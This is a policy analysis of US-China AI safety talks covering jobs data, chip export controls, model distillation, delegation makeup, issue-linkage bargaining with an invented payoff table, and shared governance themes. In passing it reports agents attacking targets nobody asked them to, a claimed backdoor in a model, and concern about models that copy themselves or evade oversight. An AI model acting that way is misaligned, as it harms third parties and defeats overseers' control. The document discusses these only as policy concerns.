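Chinese officials would have more reason to object than American ones. The United States already publishes most of its employment figures, so China would learn little in return for sharing its own. The State Council has also promised that AI Plus will bring "new job openings", and officials might not want to give a foreign government figures that showed job losses. American objections would come mainly from people who want to spend all of the dialogue on testing and incidents.

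A more ambitious version would be joint research: "Economists from the two countries will study how AI agents affect jobs in software and customer service, and publish their findings together." The researchers would need money, company records and a promise from both governments not to suppress the results. They would also need to try the same agents in both countries, which would be difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China. American officials who ruled out technical collaboration in 2024 might see the study as a way around the companies' restrictions. Chinese officials might object to publishing anything on unemployment that they had not approved.

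The economists could avoid some of this by working in parallel, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends for the safety talks. Each team would apply the same method to its own country's records and models, then meet the other to compare results, without sending company data across the border. Korinek advises policymakers to "prepare for a range" of outcomes, and the teams could start by agreeing on a few scenarios, such as a year in which agents take over a tenth of customer-service work.

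The item could also be a policy commitment, such as "Each government will require companies to give workers 90 days' notice before replacing them with AI." Both countries would need new rules, and Trump has opposed new regulation of AI. Officials would also have to decide when AI was the reason for a dismissal, and an employer could easily disguise such a dismissal as ordinary restructuring. In China, a notice period might slow the adoption of AI agents, which the State Council wants to speed up.

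Washington think tanks would also object on principle. R Street, which generally favours free markets, warns in *AI Dialogue with China* against turning dialogue into formal constraints where compliance is hard to verify. It cites the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them. The comparison fits employment law poorly, because a government that broke its promise on notice periods would mainly hurt its own workers. But its companies could then automate faster than their foreign rivals, and American businesses would complain.

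Of the three versions, only the exchange of figures could begin without new laws or much money. It would still need people who have not been part of the talks. The White House's list of the agencies at Geneva includes neither country's labour ministry.

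## Deciding whether to discuss chips, copied models and access

The United States and China can compare employment figures without either giving anything up. Chips and distillation are harder economic subjects to discuss, because on each one country objects to what the other is doing now. China wants the United States to loosen its export controls on chips, and the United States wants Chinese companies to stop distillation, the training of models on the output of American ones. Each side tends to call the other's complaint a distraction from AI safety.

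Both complaints have some connection to safety. A company that copies a closed model's abilities into an open-weight one could make those abilities available to the criminals and terrorists Bessent wanted to keep away from powerful models. Chinese officials can hardly judge an American safety proposal without asking whether it would also slow their industry. But Washington regards its chip controls as a national security matter that it should decide alone, and China's commerce ministry regards distillation as an ordinary commercial issue.

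### Export controls from Geneva to Shenzhen

The Chinese delegation raised American restrictions in Geneva in 2024, and the foreign ministry publicly protested against them afterwards. The US trade representative said that chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit two years later (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened one control by clearing exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful processors, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) reports that China told its customs officers not to admit the chips. Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, for up to 75,000 chips each. Stan reports that very few had arrived by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in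 September.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, explains why Beijing might refuse chips it has complained about not getting. Washington could cut off the supply at any time, so Chinese officials would rather use weaker Huawei chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. If he is right, offering H200s would give Washington little bargaining power. Beijing may still care about other controls. The United States has not agreed to sell more advanced designs such as the B30A, and Chinese companies have been renting American chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese customs has no authority.

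The November rule deals with those rented chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer qualifies as American, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presented it as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

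The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In September Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but the meeting went ahead despite the rule. According to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), on 1 December the ministry accused Washington of "malicious suppression", listing export controls as one form of it, and complained that American measures went against what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry was responding to American advice to companies about the risks of operating in China, so this was a general complaint and not a reply to the new chip rule.

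### Distillation and access to American models

On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, they reported that the companies had collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

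The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that these companies used it to extract abilities that American developers restrict, and hid what they were doing. They describe "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that get users past geographical blocks, and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions. They also think the Chinese government probably knew, which would give Washington a better reason to complain to Beijing, though knowing about a practice is much less serious than ordering it. If the government did not know, the companies were only breaking American developers' terms of use, and the developers could deal with that themselves.

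The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but spent most of its statement defending distillation as common practice. It said some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. It also accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards" and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

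The ministry's comparison is only partly fair, because an American company that distils an open Chinese model is using something its developer has given away, while a Chinese company that distils Claude is using a service that Anthropic refuses to sell it.

American officials may also have overstated their case. In July Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with knowledge taken from Anthropic. Khalid notes that Moonshot released K3 only 15 days after Anthropic restored worldwide access to Claude Fable 5. He quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who thought 15 days was far too little time to copy one model and train another. This is a strong objection to the claim that Moonshot copied Fable 5, but the agencies' accusation goes back to 2024 and covers many earlier models.

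Khalid thought distillation was the item "most likely to poison the meeting" then planned for mid-September. The two governments might do less damage by discussing only false accounts and unauthorised resellers, without settling whether distillation itself is wrong. Even that would be awkward for the Americans, who would have to explain how their companies detect distillation. The agencies believe Chinese companies already check for such defences.

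China has its own complaint about access to models, because Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda. Chinese institutions also do not fully trust American models. Xiao mentions that Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in the model. This distrust is compatible with wanting access, because a security team may well want to examine a tool that it would never let colleagues install.

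### The argument that safety is a pretext

Many people in China suspect that the United States talks about AI safety to keep its lead. ChinaTechNews reports an estimate that China has access to only about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. An agreement by both countries to develop AI more slowly might preserve that gap. Washington has already justified export controls on national security grounds, and safety could become another justification. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television that had set conditions for the September talks, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

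On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave these critics new material with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

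Amodei also wanted the United States to slow China's progress in AI. ABC News reports that he would keep the restrictions on advanced chips. ChinaTechNews adds that he would block sales of chip-making equipment and crack down on distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Two months later the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote use. Yet Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

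Beijing responded on 14 September. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), and the Global Times described Amodei's essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The description is hostile but not a misreading, because Amodei asked Beijing to cooperate in a slowdown and also asked Washington to slow China's progress whether or not Beijing agreed.

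The best American reply is that a close race would be more dangerous for everyone. In May, Anthropic had argued for tighter controls that would give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. According to a summary by the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic expects that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. A country that is well ahead has more time to test and regulate.

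Amodei's plan would also restrain American companies. His company, Anthropic, accepted outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that by early December Amodei had proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors. He would be unlikely to start with his own company if he only wanted to hold China back.

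This reply answers the charge of bad faith better than the charge of unfairness, because China would still come second. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any slowdown that puts it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The reply also depends on the American government using its lead to be careful. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown because he wants to stay ahead. A Chinese official could accept everything Anthropic says about races and still doubt that the United States would slow down once it was safely ahead.

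### China's reluctance to negotiate from behind

ChinaTechNews reports that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations with the United States in areas where it thinks it lags. A country that is behind has less to offer in return. On AI, Beijing has often asked Washington to ease chip controls as a condition for talks.

An adviser to the Chinese government, whom ChinaTechNews does not name, thinks Beijing may no longer feel the need to tie AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models since April. Other events fit his account. Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, at a summit where the Americans say chip controls did not come up, and in November he met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. But this is one adviser's opinion, and Beijing could still object to chip controls even if it stopped making them a condition for talks.

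In May, Bessent gave the opposite explanation, that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. If he is right, tighter controls could help the talks by preserving the American lead. But if the adviser is right that Chinese officials talk more readily when they feel confident, successfully holding China back could lead them to reinstate the old condition.

### Separating the talks from chip controls

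Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants narrow safety talks that do not cover export controls. He believes China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions. Domino Theory reports that he would tighten the controls at the same time, to "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". Washington could then develop the AI rules it thought best and press China to adopt them. He does not expect tighter controls to rule out cooperation on safety.

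MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the talks, but they would protect China's interests as well. They think Washington should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the purpose of the controls. In November MacCarthy went further and favoured relaxing the controls, because he thinks they only help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. Thorbecke, who writes about technology in Asia for Bloomberg, wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest too.

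Keeping chips out of the talks works better if the talks are modest than if they are ambitious. If officials only exchange test methods, China loses little by leaving chips aside. McGuire hopes for more, including agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Beijing would then have to accept limits while Washington tightened China's chip supply. Chinese sceptics say the talks are meant to achieve something very close to this.

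Others doubt that Washington can keep the subjects separate. Triolo complains that Anthropic has not explained how deeper engagement on safety would survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He argues that the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI, so they should be open to compromise. The Shenzhen meeting gives McGuire some support, since the new rule did not prevent it. But the meeting was a weak test because the two presidents agreed on so little about AI there.

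The two subjects are also hard to keep separate when the same people handle both. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also Washington's main spokesman for the dialogue. He may treat the two subjects as separate, but Chinese negotiators have little reason to do the same.

### How issue linkage works

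The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained the case for linkage in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Some agreements would produce an overall gain but leave one country worse off, so it refuses. The winner could pay the loser, but governments often find open payments politically impossible. Linking the agreement to a second issue on which the loser gains can replace the payment.

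James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, argued in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can make a deal possible, but can also ruin one that was within reach, for instance by introducing a dispute the parties cannot settle. In that case, they do better to drop the issue.

The example below uses invented numbers to show both effects. Each number is a country's gain or loss compared with having no agreement.

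| Agreement (invented payoffs) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | +2 | +2 |
| Ease chip controls | −5 | +5 |
| Limit open-weight releases | +6 | −4 |
| Share warnings and ease chip controls | −3 | +7 |
| Share warnings and limit open-weight releases | +8 | −2 |
| All three | +3 | +3 |

Both countries would accept an agreement to share warnings, which is worth 2 to each. If China also insists on easier chip controls, the United States gets 2 − 5 = −3 and refuses. If the United States instead asks for limits on open-weight models and offers nothing in return, China gets 2 − 4 = −2 and refuses. A deal with all three gives the United States 2 − 5 + 6 = 3 and China 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, so both do better than by sharing warnings alone.

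Easing chip controls adds nothing to the combined total, because China gains exactly what the United States loses. The extra value comes from the limits on open-weight models, from which the United States gains 6 and China loses only 4. The chips take the place of a payment, as in Tollison and Willett's account.

MacCarthy and Schonander reject this exchange of chips for limits on open models. Even with these favourable numbers, governments that insist on all three or nothing would risk a sure gain of 2 for a possible gain of 3. That makes sense only if they think the chance of success is better than two in three.

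They do not have to take that risk, because the exchange of chips for open-weight limits is worth 1 to each country even without the warnings (6 − 5 for the United States and 5 − 4 for China). Officials could agree to share warnings first and negotiate the exchange in separate talks. In this example, linking chips to open-weight models can help, but neither country gains by making the warnings depend on the result.

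The outcome also depends on how much China wants chips. If easier controls were worth only 3 to China, all three measures together would give it 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, less than it would get from warnings alone. China's refusal of the H200 and the adviser's remarks suggest that Washington could overestimate how much China will concede in exchange for chips.

### Distrust, enforcement and domestic politics

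The numbers apply only if both governments keep their promises. If the United States eased its controls and Chinese companies kept publishing their strongest models, the United States would end up with −3 and China with 7. If Chinese companies held back and the United States restored its controls a year later, China would end up with −2 and the United States with 8. Each government would therefore want the other to go first. Some officials may also care mainly about which country is ahead, and an agreement that gave both sides 3 would not interest them.

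Some promises would be easier to enforce than others. Anyone can see that a company has published a model's weights, but the two governments would first have to agree on which models are too capable to publish. Washington could quickly stop issuing chip licences, but it could not get back chips that had already arrived, and nobody can recall published weights. The two sides might proceed in small steps, trading a few months of licences for a few months of restraint. Chinese companies would then rely on a supply that Washington could end at any time, which is the dependence MacCarthy thinks Beijing wants to avoid.

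Using a single number for each country also leaves out disagreements within it. Nvidia would gain from looser controls, while Anthropic wants tighter ones. Chinese companies that attract users by giving models away would be hurt most by open-weight limits, and the imported chips might go to their competitors. In Washington, MacCarthy sees a bipartisan consensus for putting more pressure on Chinese AI companies, and members of Congress have been trying to write tougher chip limits into law. If they succeeded, Trump might be unable to deliver the chips he had offered, and Chinese negotiators would have to consider that risk before giving up anything in return.

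## Choosing the officials, the channel and the format

Trump's negotiators can offer only what Congress and their own departments will let them deliver, and Chinese negotiators have their own limits. What the talks can cover therefore depends heavily on which officials each government sends, whatever is on the agenda.

### Who went to Geneva

Two officials led the American delegation in May 2024: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The White House said they brought officials from its own staff and from the State and Commerce departments. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting for China. The ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs translated, lists five other Chinese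 bodies: the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

The delegation lists only partly support the usual account of Geneva, in which a technical American delegation met a political Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. But four of the six Chinese bodies regulate or promote technology at home. One of them, the internet regulator, published its framework on loss of control of AI four months later, so the delegation probably included someone who could have discussed the subject seriously.

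The Americans were less technical than the account suggests. Chhabra and Center both held policy posts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which agencies matter in each capital, describes the Geneva meeting as the work of generalist diplomats and security council staff, with technical expertise "sorely lacking". The Commerce Department could have sent people who test models, people who enforce export controls, or both. The lists don't show which, because neither government named most of its participants. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government listed its defence ministry.

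The delegations differed more clearly in who led them. China's foreign ministry has an arms control department that handles negotiations on global AI governance, but Beijing put the North America department in charge. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relations with Washington, with AI safety second, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange about risk. A department that manages relations with the United States would naturally raise the biggest complaint in those relations, chip controls. More Chinese engineers might have made little difference while Yang led the delegation.

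### From May to September 2026

Bessent's estimate of four to eight weeks would have put the first session in June or early July. It came after about eighteen weeks, and even then Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI as part of trade consultations.

Part of the delay came from Beijing. In July one of Reuters' sources expected Chinese authorities to take another month to decide which ministries would take part, according to the agency's report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The talks would also have differed depending on which of the rumoured candidates led the delegation. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour about Cai Qi, a member of the party's seven-person Politburo Standing Committee, who they thought would make the first meeting more political. In early September Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the leader might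 instead be He, Bessent's usual counterpart, or Ding Xuexiang, another Standing Committee member, who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Ding would have brought more authority over AI than a trade negotiator, but because he is also responsible for semiconductors, he could hardly have left chip controls out.

Washington was not ready either. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, after Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the order. The Asia Society describes both episodes as signs of how contested the office is.

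American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks solely on AI before Xi's visit, ChinaTechNews reports. According to Chen's sources, Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the talks mattered, and saw them as a major result for the summit. Yet by early September a US Treasury spokesperson would say only that the two sides "may meet in October".

That was before 8 September, when American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation. The quarrel that followed probably made a separate session less likely, but the American timetable had already slipped. A simpler explanation is that both governments needed a trade meeting before the summit anyway, and adding AI to its agenda was easier than agreeing on a new delegation. The officials for that meeting were already in contact. Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and He had spoken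 by video for more than an hour in late July to prepare for Xi's visit, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

### What the trade channel gains and loses

The trade channel gives the talks authority. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations, and Bessent could take ideas straight to him. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Four days later, at the White House, the presidents agreed to set one up, whereas the Lima statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year.

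It also provides continuity. The same three officials spoke in July and met in September, and Bessent described the New York talks as picking up where they had "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). In November he was preparing to go to Shenzhen to continue the dialogue. Negotiators who know each other spend less time on introductions and have some idea of what the other side can get approved at home.

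The main drawback of having the Treasury lead is the loss of technical depth. Two politicians can agree to create a notification mechanism, for example, but somebody else has to decide which of the thousands of odd things that AI systems do should trigger a call. The Asia Society also notes that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player on AI in the US government, so Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a seat.

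The trade channel also mixes AI with commercial disputes. Bessent and Greer presented the alert proposal at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, along with the new Board of Trade, and Greer then discussed lower tariffs on farm goods and medical devices, Sedensky reports. In July, when Fox Business asked Bessent about the planned AI talks, he complained of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. That month, Greer said he was looking closely at how China was spreading its AI, to make sure American companies could compete fairly. These are proper concerns for a trade representative. But if an American at the table asked how a Chinese company had trained its latest model, the Chinese delegation would have to guess whether he was asking about safety or preparing a trade case.

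Another possible channel was through Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister. They met at a G20 event in North Carolina in early September, and Kratsios called the meeting "great". Chen's source thought both might join the AI talks. A channel led by them would be closer to the technology and further from tariffs. However, Kratsios has mostly worked on promoting AI, and the Asia Society sees little sign that he has concentrated on governing frontier models. He would also lack Bessent's standing as the president's negotiator with China.

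### Expertise and authority in different offices

American officials wanted a joint working group whose members had both technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, according to ChinaTechNews. Setting it up was their priority for the talks they hoped to hold before Xi's visit. But few people in either government have both, a problem the Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". Officials who know how to test a model usually lack the authority to make decisions, and vice versa.

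In Washington, CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but the companies take part voluntarily and CAISI can't stop a release. The National Security Agency has far more influence and strong technical skills, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a top-secret setting. The working group would lean towards the field of whichever agency supplied the American experts, which is general testing for CAISI, cyberattacks for the NSA and weapons for the Energy Department.

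Trump's June order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, so that agencies can assess its hacking ability. The benchmark used to decide which models qualify is classified. American experts might therefore have to talk about testing with Chinese colleagues without discussing their own government's most important test.

In China, AI policy involves the ministries of foreign affairs, industry, science, state security and public security, as well as the internet regulator, the planning agency and the armed forces. None has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing told ChinaTechNews that the party might be ready to create a "leading group" on AI. The party uses such groups, often chaired by Xi, to centralise decisions that involve several agencies. A leading group would help Americans work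 out whom to negotiate with, though China would still need people who can test models.

American veterans of earlier talks also complain that Chinese envoys only repeat prepared points. Center, who helped lead the Geneva delegation, thinks China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" doesn't suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. He saw it first-hand, but he also has an interest in blaming the other side for a disappointing meeting. The scripting may partly result from the number of agencies involved. If six agencies have to approve a position, a delegate who improvises in Geneva has to answer to five others at home.

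American officials also have difficulty speaking for their country. Semafor reported in May that opinion in Washington was divided, and not neatly by party. Some supporters of a channel with China were wary of trusting Beijing, while others thought talks could backfire. An American official who agreed to something in a working group could not be sure that Congress, or even another department, would support it.

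Shortly before the Washington summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, thought the two sides were unlikely to agree on a working group. "It might also need some accident or crisis," he added.

### Chinese complaints about the American side

In July 2026, an anonymous source told Reuters that China wanted real engagement and technical discussions from the United States rather than political talks, much the same complaint that Americans had made about Geneva. That is only one person's account, and few governments would say they wanted political talks. But analysts cited in the same report said China's priorities were the Mythos model, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. A treasury secretary could address the last of these, but the first two would need people who knew how the model worked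 and how the government reviewed it.

Chinese officials also doubt that the United States regulates AI enough to keep any promises it makes. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in September that the Chinese side had raised this concern about the most advanced models. The complaint goes back at least to the Geneva meeting, after which Geopolitechs reported that Chinese companies already had to follow rules on watermarks, training data and safety evaluation, while the United States relied on companies' voluntary commitments and an executive order that might not survive an election. As a result, the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence in Washington's will or ability to regulate.

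Later events have given them more reason for doubt. The Geneva channel and Center's former State Department post both ended with the change of administration, and the review of frontier models under Trump's order is still voluntary. Center wants Chinese delegates with the power to negotiate, but a Chinese delegate could fairly question the value of an American promise about testing if OpenAI or Anthropic can decline the test.

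In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan calls for a reciprocal exchange of incident reports and evaluation methods, and warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. CAISI would therefore be a sensitive partner. It has more testing expertise than any other American office, but it also assesses Chinese models, and the Asia Society considers such assessments sometimes politicised. If a working group started from CAISI's tests, Chinese members might feel that they were there to be examined.

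Some Chinese commentators expect little from the talks in any format. Before the September meeting, Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted at most "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times. On this view, China mainly wants access to technology and looser export controls, and no choice of American experts would make either more likely.

### Exchange, parallel steps or negotiated limits

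MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange of technical practice, in which specialists from government agencies compare how they test models before release, how they try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and how they keep models within safe environments. Neither side would have to make concessions. The exchange would follow what the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls a trans-governmental network, in which regulators in the same field stay in direct contact. It could produce a shared understanding of a few risks, and perhaps a commitment to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. Red lines might follow once the two sides trusted each other more.

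The exchange would fail if the wrong people came, or if the right people could say very little. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in *MAD problem*, an article on how the two countries might cooperate, that data for monitoring the safety of AI is hard to separate from information that helps to develop it. Cautious experts might therefore share only what they had already published. The two governments could instead agree on how to test models but keep the results to themselves. Both would then look for the same dangerous behaviour without revealing their companies' secrets, but neither would learn if the other had found something alarming.

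Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours parallel steps, in which each government acts for its own reasons, without making its measures depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow his term for their own proposal, and the two are compatible because the governments could hold the exchange in the meeting and take parallel steps afterwards. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, explains in *MAD problem* why this might work even without coordination. If officials in both countries read the same technical papers and share a similar "ground truth", they may both respond sensibly.

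Parallel steps suit measures that benefit a country even if it acts alone. A company that protects its model from thieves is safer whatever its foreign rivals do. Jiang expected something like this after the Washington summit, with each side taking its own safety measures and perhaps sharing a little more information.

Parallel action works poorly when a measure would put a country at a disadvantage unless the other took it too. A government that made its companies delay a profitable model would worry that the rival's companies would take their customers. Parallel action can also make things worse, since each government may have its own reasons to do less. At the G20 event in North Carolina, China signed the American-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage rules written specifically for AI. Chen calls this a rare case of the two countries agreeing on technology.

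Of the three formats, only McGuire's plan for negotiated limits could bring about restraint that neither government would choose alone. It also requires the most of the delegates, who would need the power to commit their governments, an agreed definition of what they were limiting and a way to check that companies complied. The United States has no mandatory review of models to build on, and China has no agency clearly in charge of evaluating them. Because McGuire would ask more of China than of the United States, Chinese delegates would have a reason to refuse even if the technical problems were solved. A failed negotiation could also do more damage than an unproductive exchange, because each side would suspect the other of having planned to cheat.

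The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years, and thinks it could combine technical channels between expert bodies with political oversight and a few narrow measures to build confidence. The arrangements so far already look a little like this. Bessent's plan in November to compare testing practices is an exchange, while the incident channel is a small negotiated commitment. There is still no publicly known group of named experts who meet regularly.

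### What unofficial talks contribute

Unofficial talks can continue when governments stop meeting. Brookings describes one such dialogue, in which R. David Edelman took part for seven years, including the two years after Geneva when official working sessions lapsed.

Between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended an early agreement that only humans should make nuclear launch decisions. It warned that arguing over chip controls would get nowhere, and that American criticism of Chinese surveillance would push the talks into a "cul-de-sac". In Geneva each government still complained about the other, and the two reached the nuclear agreement in Lima six months later. American officials wanted that agreement anyway, so the advice may not have caused it, but it was a better guide to what could succeed than either government's announced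 agenda.

Go-betweens can also test a proposal before a government has to defend it. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue, sounded out Chinese contacts on American ideas for the September talks, Chen's source said. If the contacts had disliked an idea, Washington could have dropped it quietly. In late August the two sides discussed guardrails in Beijing at a "track 1.5" meeting, which mixes officials with outsiders. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who took part, mentioned it on social media.

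China wants more unofficial talks, and participants argue that these build understanding and prepare the way for formal ones. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies to the talks, ChinaTechNews reports. The request for Mythos at the meeting in Singapore must have strengthened this suspicion. Anthropic's staff could refuse that request on the spot, but an academic might reveal something useful about a model's weaknesses without noticing.

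Some Americans want to learn about China in much the same way. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July for renewed official talks because they show Americans where China is going with AI and where it has failed. Without them, she said, Washington could no longer understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow reports. Her remarks would give Chinese security officials who read them reasons to script their delegates too.

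## Turning a shared concern into agreed terms

Delegates who can say little in a meeting can still start with what their governments and companies have published. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 such documents to find subjects on which the two countries describe the same risks or favour the same kinds of rules.

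### Common ground on paper

In April 2024 the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. People fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they described. The team then graded the overlap on each topic as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" if it mostly differed.

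Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells people at home. That makes the results more useful to negotiators, since a standards committee writing for a domestic audience has little reason to soften its wording for a foreign rival.

Only two risks showed "strong" overlap: AI systems that fail to work as required, and systems whose users are told too little about them. Overlap was also strong on two approaches to governance, using AI itself to improve safety and bringing companies, academics and officials together to discuss rules. It was only moderate on most subjects that matter to the official talks, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing, outside audits and the registration of powerful models. It was weak on privacy, liability and rules about disclosing information, and the last of these is a problem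 for anyone designing an incident channel.

In testing, for example, the two countries use similar words for different policies. Documents from both call for tests before and after a model's release. American tests measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could already do using the internet. The closest Chinese equivalent, from a state-linked institute, put hazardous chemicals in a category of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refused to give a forbidden recipe might pass the Chinese test and still be able to help a chemist with the difficult steps. Two delegations could truthfully agree that they both test for chemical risks, but they would learn nothing from this until their engineers compared the test questions.

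The Chinese and American passages also come from different kinds of sources. Companies wrote nearly half of the Chinese passages but only about 12 per cent of the American ones, most of which came from the executive branch. The strong grade for using AI to improve safety, for example, is based on comparing a presidential order with documents from the Chinese companies Tencent and Zhipu. The grades also depended on judgement. Two researchers assigned them separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not formally measure how consistent the labelling was. Siddiqui and colleagues add that common ground on a subject does not make it the most valuable one to discuss.

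### What has changed since 2024

Much of the study's American evidence is out of date because it came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order's requirement that developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations was the main American counterpart to China's system of registering algorithms. Review under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. The American evidence for both strong grades on governance also came largely from Biden's order, so those grades would need new evidence. The grades for reliability and transparency are less affected, because their American evidence comes from a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published before Biden's order.

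Evidence of Chinese concern about loss of control has grown. In mid-2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of these risks in American documents. China's internet regulator has since included loss of control in two safety frameworks and a set of guidelines for AI agents. Someone who repeated the study today might well find that Chinese government texts on the subject are more detailed than American ones.

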